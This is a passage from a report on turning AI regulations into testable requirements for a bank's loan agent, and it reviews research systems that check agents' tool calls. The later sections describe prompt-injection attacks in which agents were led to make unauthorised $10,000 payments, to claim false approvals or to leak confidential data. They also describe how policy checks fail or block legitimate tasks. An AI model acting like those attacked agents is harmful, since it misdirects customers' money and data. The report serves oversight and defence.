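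Modulos sells this software, so it has a reason to emphasise overlap, but its basic argument is right. The bank needs records of its agent's tool calls in every market, and having four teams design four logging systems would be wasteful. A crosswalk also gives lawyers and engineers in different countries a shared vocabulary. When a Singaporean engineer mentions a checkpoint, a colleague in Frankfurt can look up the related part of Article 14.

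Crosswalks may be most useful for showing which duties don't match. Modulos' *AI governance frameworks compared* splits the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 into specific tasks. It counts 59 that all three share and 63 that only the EU requires, so a company that had completed every NIST and ISO task would still have those 63 to do. The number depends on how Modulos split the texts, but a list of unmatched duties is a good place for a compliance team to start.

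The main objection to crosswalks is that they compare texts, while compliance depends on what a company and its agent do. The ISO table matches NIST's subcategory on oversight processes, Map 3.5, to clauses on development processes, technical documentation and information for users. The bank could satisfy much of what these clauses require with well-written documents. Suppose it then matched Map 3.5 to Article 14 of the EU AI Act because both are about human oversight. Its documents would be in order, but the bank would be breaking the law if employees had no working way to stop the loan agent.

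Sharing controls across frameworks saves work but can make this kind of error worse. If one test is counted as meeting a duty in each of five frameworks and one of the matches is wrong, the bank will have a record showing that it met a duty it never tested. The bank should be strictest about matches where a voluntary recommendation stands in for a binding duty. For those, a lawyer should read both texts in full and write down what the EU duty adds.

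For every match, the bank's own crosswalk should record the relation, the reason for it, the legal force of each side and the version of each text. With the versions recorded, the bank can find the rows it needs to recheck when NIST publishes its revised framework.

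## Turning mapped obligations into engineering requirements

Before its engineers can build much from the crosswalk, the bank has to rewrite the matched duties as engineering requirements, which are statements precise enough to build from and to test with a clear pass or fail. A row may accurately match Singapore's advice on approvals to Article 14 of the EU AI Act and explain how the two differ, but engineers can't work out from it what the payment system should do when the loan agent asks to pay out €4,000.

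### What makes a requirement testable

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need and its constraints and conditions. A requirement should be "very specific, precise and unambiguous", and its conditions should be measurable. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the professional body for systems engineers, has 42 rules that go into more detail. For example, writers should name the responsible party as the subject, put one thought in each sentence, state when the requirement applies and give a measurable target.

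An engineering requirement drawn from a legal duty should have five parts: one subject, one action, a condition, a threshold and a means of verification. The duty to keep logs for a minimum period in Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act has all five. The deployer (subject) must keep (action) the logs under its control (condition) for at least six months (threshold), and a tester can verify this by asking for entries that are almost six months old. But the article also requires the period to be "appropriate" to the system's purpose, which a tester cannot check.

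Article 14 of the EU AI Act is too vague, as written, to serve as an engineering requirement. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, with "appropriate" interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. It sets no threshold, so two competent testers could examine the same loan agent and disagree about whether it complies. INCOSE lists "appropriate" and "effective" among the vague terms to avoid, along with "adequate", "reasonable" and "significant". Legislators have a good reason to use such words, since the same article has to cover exam marking, border control and lending.

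Adding a number doesn't always make a requirement testable. Modern Requirements, a software vendor, gives "Increase website loading speed by 1 second" as an example of a proper requirement. A tester would still need to know which pages it covers, which connection to use, and what the loading time was before.

INCOSE also warns against absolutes such as "never" and "100%". This is good advice for anything the model decides, because no bank can guarantee that a model will never misjudge an applicant. But code in the payment system can reject every expired token, so it is usually better to make the software around the model the subject of a requirement.

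To make Article 14 testable, the bank could require its reviewers to reject at least 80% of the fake bad payouts it plants each quarter. If their true catch rate were only 80%, they would catch 87 or more out of 100 about 5% of the time, so a score of 87 would support the claim of at least 80% with roughly 95% confidence. But the bank, not the Act, sets the 80% threshold. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 distinguishes requirements verification, which checks whether a requirement is well formed, from requirements validation, which checks whether it defines the system that the people concerned want. The bank's requirement is well formed. For it to pass validation, the bank's lawyers, and perhaps eventually a court, would have to accept that an 80% catch rate is what Article 14 means by effective oversight.

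### Merging duties from several frameworks

The bank can merge its duties in five steps:

1. Write each duty under five headings: the trigger, the responsible party, the action, the threshold and the evidence. Leave a heading blank if the source has nothing for it.
2. Group the duties that call for similar actions.
3. Compare the thresholds in each group. If they are on the same scale, take the stricter one. If they differ in kind, keep both as separate requirements. If no system could meet both, build a separate version for each jurisdiction.
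4. Fill in the blanks, and record who chose each value and why.
5. Note the legal force of every source.

In the third step, it helps to treat each duty as the set of designs it permits. A design must be in every set to meet the merged requirement. A bank that can meet Singapore's one-hour deadline for serious IT incidents can also meet the EU's four-hour one, so it should plan for one hour everywhere. An agent can have both a stop button and approval before a payout, since they are separate features.

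"Stricter" does not always point in one direction. The 25 months for which US lenders must generally keep application records may be longer than the GDPR allows. Suppose the bank can justify keeping EU borrowers' records for only 12 months. The permitted periods, in months, are then

EU: 6 ≤ m ≤ 12  and  US: m ≥ 25,

and no value of m satisfies both. The bank needs one retention period for EU borrowers and another for US borrowers.

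Engineers need to know which requirements are legally binding and which they are free to relax. This matters most when a voluntary recommendation conflicts with a binding duty. Singapore's advice to make failure records impossible to delete cannot override the GDPR's right to erasure, so the bank follows the GDPR in the EU. The distinction also matters when the stricter threshold is voluntary. The bank may choose to apply Singapore's checkpoints to EU borrowers, but if they cause long delays, it can replace them with another effective form of oversight.

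### Ten requirements for the loan agent

The table applies this procedure to the bank's loan agent. The bank chose any number in the table that does not appear in the sources column. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to the bank from December 2027, but the duty to tell people about the AI already applies.

| Requirement | Source clauses and legal force | Test | What stays a matter of judgement | Result |
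|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout approval: if a payout would take an applicant's total above €5,000 in 30 days, the payment system holds it until a named employee approves | Singapore, checkpoints (voluntary); AI Act, Article 14 (binding, but generally no approval in advance); China's Opinions, point 6 (not binding on companies); NIST, oversight process (voluntary) | Request three €4,000 loans for one applicant, with a message from the agent that an employee has approved them; the system pays only the first | Whether €5,000 is the right limit | One build |
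| Stopping: when an authorised employee presses stop, the scaffolding blocks all further tool calls within two seconds | AI Act, Article 14 (binding); China's Opinions, point 10 (not binding on companies); NIST, override role (voluntary) | Press stop at each stage of a test loan and search the log for later calls | What counts as a safe state for a half-finished loan | One build |
| Reviewer performance: reviewers reject at least 80% of planted bad payouts each quarter | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (binding); Singapore, audits of oversight (voluntary); NIST, oversight process (voluntary) | Plant 100 bad payouts and count the rejections; 87 or more support the claim | Whether 80% makes oversight effective, and whether the fakes resemble real errors | No test settles it |
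| Credentials: the payment system accepts only tokens that name the agent, officer, account and maximum amount, and expire within ten minutes | Singapore and NIST's identity work (voluntary); EU financial rules on identifiable users (binding, but debatable for agents); AI Act, Article 15 (binding, general cybersecurity); China's Opinions, point 6 (not binding on companies) | Present an expired token, a copied token without its key, and a €4,001 request with a €4,000 token; the system rejects all three | How narrow the agent's permissions should be | One build |
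| Log content: for each tool call, the scaffolding records the time, agent, officer, inputs, result and software versions | Singapore (voluntary); AI Act, Article 12 (binding, but lists no fields for lending); China's Opinions, point 7 (not binding on companies); NIST SP 800-53 (voluntary for the bank) | An outsider reconstructs 20 random payouts from the log alone | Which other events are relevant to risk | One build |
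| Log storage: each jurisdiction's log store keeps local borrowers' entries for the local period | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6), at least six months; GDPR, no longer than necessary; US lending rules, 25 months for application records; China's Cybersecurity Law, at least six months, and its data export rules (all binding) | Retrieve entries almost at the end of each period, search for older ones, and try to open the Shanghai log from Frankfurt | How long the bank needs EU borrowers' data | Separate builds |
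| AI notice: in the first message to each person, the email tool puts an AI label and the bank's name at the top | AI Act, Article 50(1) (binding now); China's labelling rules (binding); California's law on bots (binding, but narrower); Singapore (voluntary) | Send 100 test messages, some to new people in old email threads, and search for the label | Whether readers notice and understand the label | One build |
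| Retesting: the release system blocks any change to the model, tools or system prompt that has not passed 300 test loans | AI Act, Articles 9 and 43(4) (binding); Singapore, workflow tests (voluntary); NIST, Measure function (voluntary); China's Opinions, point 11 (not binding by itself) | Submit one version with a planted fault and one with no test results; the system blocks both | Whether the test loans resemble real ones, and whether a change is a substantial modification | One build |
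| Incident alert: when monitoring software detects that the agent got past a limit, it alerts the duty officer within 15 minutes | Singapore's financial regulator, one hour; EU financial rules, four hours; China, four hours for large incidents (all binding, for reports to authorities); US practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Stage a breach at 3 a.m. and time the alert | Which unwritten limits count | One build |
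| Incident reports: for each reportable incident, the incident team sends the local authority its form within the local deadline | The same binding rules, and AI Act, Article 73, 15 days or less (binding) | Hold a drill in each jurisdiction and compare the sending time with the deadline | Whether an incident is severe, major or serious | Separate builds |

Seven of the ten rows merge into one build, two need separate builds, and one cannot be settled by a test. These counts apply only to this example. A recruitment agent would face different laws, and a bank that combined log content and log storage in one row would get a different total for the same agent.

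Binding law sets a number for only three of the ten requirements (log storage, incident alerts and incident reports), and two of those three need separate builds. The others merge easily because most of the frameworks leave the threshold to the bank, and vague duties rarely conflict. The seven merged rows therefore do not show that the frameworks largely agree. If European standards or Chinese regulators later set exact figures for approvals or tests, some of the single builds may have to be split.

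Every row still requires some judgement, usually about how to set a control that clearly works or doesn't. Reviewer performance is different because the duty itself concerns how well people exercise judgement. The bank can measure reviewers' performance and still not know whether it has done enough. The table leaves out whether Chinese regulators permit the agent at all, because engineering work can't answer that.

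ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 defines a traceability matrix as a table that links requirements to their sources or to the parts that implement them. Once engineers start work, this matrix is more useful to the bank than a crosswalk. If a regulator changes a deadline, the bank can use the matrix to find the affected requirement, the code that implements it and the test to rerun.

### Systems that check each tool call

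Several of these requirements need software that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Researchers have built and tested such systems since 2025.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe one called FORGE. Its input is a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. One of their examples is close to the payout requirement:

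`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a)`

FORGE refuses action *a* if it calls a protected service and no approval is on record. FORGE also tracks which earlier messages and results may have influenced each action, so it can let an agent email outsiders in general but stop an email that draws on both a confidential file and an untrusted document.

Most companies write their policies in ordinary prose, and *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns that prose into rules for an agent. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules. Conventional software then repairs or rejects the faulty ones and keeps those that a majority of the readings support. While the agent is running, NOMOS checks its actions against the rules without using a language model. It accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent cannot get a payment through by writing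 that someone approved it. Each approval works only once, so retrying a failed payment requires a new approval.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, which enforces part of the GDPR. It expresses four of the regulation's principles (consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure) as logical conditions. C-Trace labels the personal data in each message and tool call, then checks the whole conversation so far against these conditions. For example, it blocks a marketing email if the customer has not consented to marketing, even if the customer claims in the chat to have consented yesterday.

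The table gives the main results and includes Progent, a 2025 system in which a model writes a set of permissions for each task based on the user's request.

| System and test | Failures without it | Failures with it | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, airline customer service | 66.3% of calls that changed something broke the policy | 2.6% | Agents completed more tasks |
| NOMOS, retail customer service | 30.8% | 6.9% | No clear loss |
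| NOMOS, banking tasks under attack | 46.5% of attacks succeeded | 0% | Completed tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8% when there was no attack |
| Progent on the same banking tasks, as Yu and colleagues ran it | 46.5% | 5.6% | Fell from 79.2% to 62.5% |
| FORGE, office, banking and travel tasks under attack | 14.1% of attacks succeeded | 0.9% | Fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
| C-Trace, correct data labels | Up to 100% of attack conversations led to a violation, depending on the agent and attack | 0% | No false alarms |
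| C-Trace, 10% error rate in the labels | The same | Up to 12% of violations got through | Up to 16% false alarms |

Most of these results are not comparable because the agents and tests differ. NOMOS and Progent were tested on the same banking tasks, but Yu and colleagues built NOMOS and could run only the automatic version of Progent. According to their paper, Progent's developers report no successful attacks with hand-written permissions.

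FORGE nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the agent then completed about a quarter fewer of its normal tasks, which would be a serious problem for the bank. Some refusals are unavoidable. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. NOMOS refused because it could not distinguish a genuine bill from a fraudulent one.

### How the checks fail

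In the NOMOS study, verification software found structural defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules that the model first wrote. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could begin. The loan agent would get stuck similarly if a rule required a complete credit file before any tool call, because it needs a tool call to get the file.

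Another faulty rule had a valid structure but the wrong meaning. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should request it. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successfully completed tasks. The bank could test a new rule against its own logs in the same way before introducing it.

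Missing rules are harder to notice than faulty ones because they don't block anything. Yu and colleagues cite results for AgentSpec, another system that enforces rules while an agent runs. When a model wrote AgentSpec's rules for agents in physical settings, about 96% of what the rules flagged was flagged correctly, but they caught only about 71% of what they should have.

A system can also enforce a policy correctly and still let an attack through because the policy has a gap. The NOMOS banking policy allowed payments to anyone the user had paid before. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent followed the attacker's instruction but sent the money to a previous payee, so NOMOS allowed the payment. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks. Most of the money in those 11 went out as four payments of $10,000, in a task where the user had only asked a question. Checking each payee would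 also not stop the loan agent from splitting a loan, so the bank's payout requirement counts the total for each applicant.

C-Trace depends on its data labels. When Kahani and colleagues removed half of the labels at random, C-Trace missed 60% of the bank sign-up agent's erasure violations. They recommend blocking an action when the labels are unclear, but this would cause more false alarms.

Not every study found that such checks help. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested some on the same family of customer service tasks as the NOMOS study and found no significant effect. It also points out that developers usually propose these systems together with their own benchmarks. By contrast, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple hand-written checks improved both safety and task success. Yu and colleagues report that in its airline test, four checks raised an older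 model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%.

The results are probably mixed partly because a check can help only when the agent would otherwise break the rule. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests of three stronger models, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The bank should therefore measure how often its agent breaks each rule before paying for software to enforce it.

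### From legal text to code

A company policy is usually easier to turn into rules than a statute. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) identifies the law's "open texture" as a central difficulty, meaning that it contains words whose meaning nobody can settle in advance for every case. In that project, AI agents translate the regulation into formal logic and people verify the result. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) similarly uses a language model to propose executable rules for GDPR provisions, which experts then review, and acknowledges that some ambiguity remains.

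A small experiment shows why the reviewers matter. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a model that translated four rule-like statements into code. Three of the translations were wrong but at first passed as correct. One always returned "true" without testing anything. Another, about a satellite and the International Space Station, measured the distance between them along the Earth's surface and ignored their altitude. Four statements are too few to estimate an error rate, but all three errors were of a dangerous kind because the code ran normally and looked plausible.

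The paper recommends that models write the candidate rules and people check them against test cases. For the bank, this means writing the tests in the table before anyone writes the code, and including cases that should fail. A check that always returns "true" would pass every test that uses a valid loan, but it would fail a test that pairs a €4,001 request with a €4,000 token.

### Proposals without test results

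Other designs go further than the tested systems, but nobody has yet shown how often they fail. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) combine fixed rules for clearly forbidden actions with a language model that assesses ambiguous ones. They illustrate this with an email agent that drafts a message and then waits for human approval, but they state that the example is not an empirical evaluation.

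Catapang proposes release gates with numerical triggers and has already published the success criteria for a future evaluation, which will make it harder to change the thresholds after seeing the results. Blycha and colleagues propose the most ambitious design, a system that would evaluate each action under the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. Some of the system's clauses would be exact rules, while others would need software to interpret their meaning. Experience with C-Trace suggests that the clauses needing interpretation will be much harder to get right.

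Kroehl's credential system is already in use. Its rules treat any action that a credential does not expressly permit as denied, and an agent that delegates its authority can narrow that authority but not expand it. The system issues and records a signed verdict, but the company relying on the verdict decides whether to act on it, so the bank's payment system would still have to block the payout. These rules are sensible for the loan agent's tokens, but the fact that the service runs does not show how many improper actions it detects.

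### Whether tests can replace judgement

A company that turns a legal duty into a test may stop thinking about the duty once it passes. Article 14 requires people who understand the loan agent and can intervene effectively. If the bank tells its staff to catch 80% of planted payouts, managers may train them to recognise the planted ones, and the score will rise while real errors get through. The bank would also have a signed report to show a regulator, so the poor oversight might be harder to detect than without the test.

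The research supports part of this objection. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based security system for agents' tools, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because a wrong rule can still give the same answer every time. Kahani and colleagues wrote their GDPR conditions in three programming languages, and the versions gave the same verdict on every conversation they compared. This shows that they implemented their interpretation consistently, but not that a court would share it. When they gave a separate model the text of the GDPR instead, it agreed with their method on 88% of the violations overall but only 71% of those about consent. They describe their conditions as one reasonable reading of the law.

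Companies often fail to meet duties that nobody tests. The airline agent in the NOMOS study had the whole policy in its instructions, yet 66.3% of its calls that changed something broke the policy. In one FORGE experiment, an agent told not to leak confidential data leaked it in all five trials. People do not necessarily do better, since Anthropic found that its testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A company whose policy promised only "effective oversight" could have had the same refusal rate for years without knowing it.

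The reply is stronger for most of the ten requirements, because leaving it unclear whether, for example, an expired token should work doesn't help anyone exercise useful judgement. The objection is right about reviewer performance and about thresholds the bank chose for itself. In these cases, a pass should count as evidence that the bank is meeting its duty, not as proof. The bank should name the person who set each threshold, keep their reasons on file, and have someone else review the threshold after any real error that the test should have caught. If reviewers catch 90% of the fakes but miss a run of real bad payouts, the bank needs to change the test.
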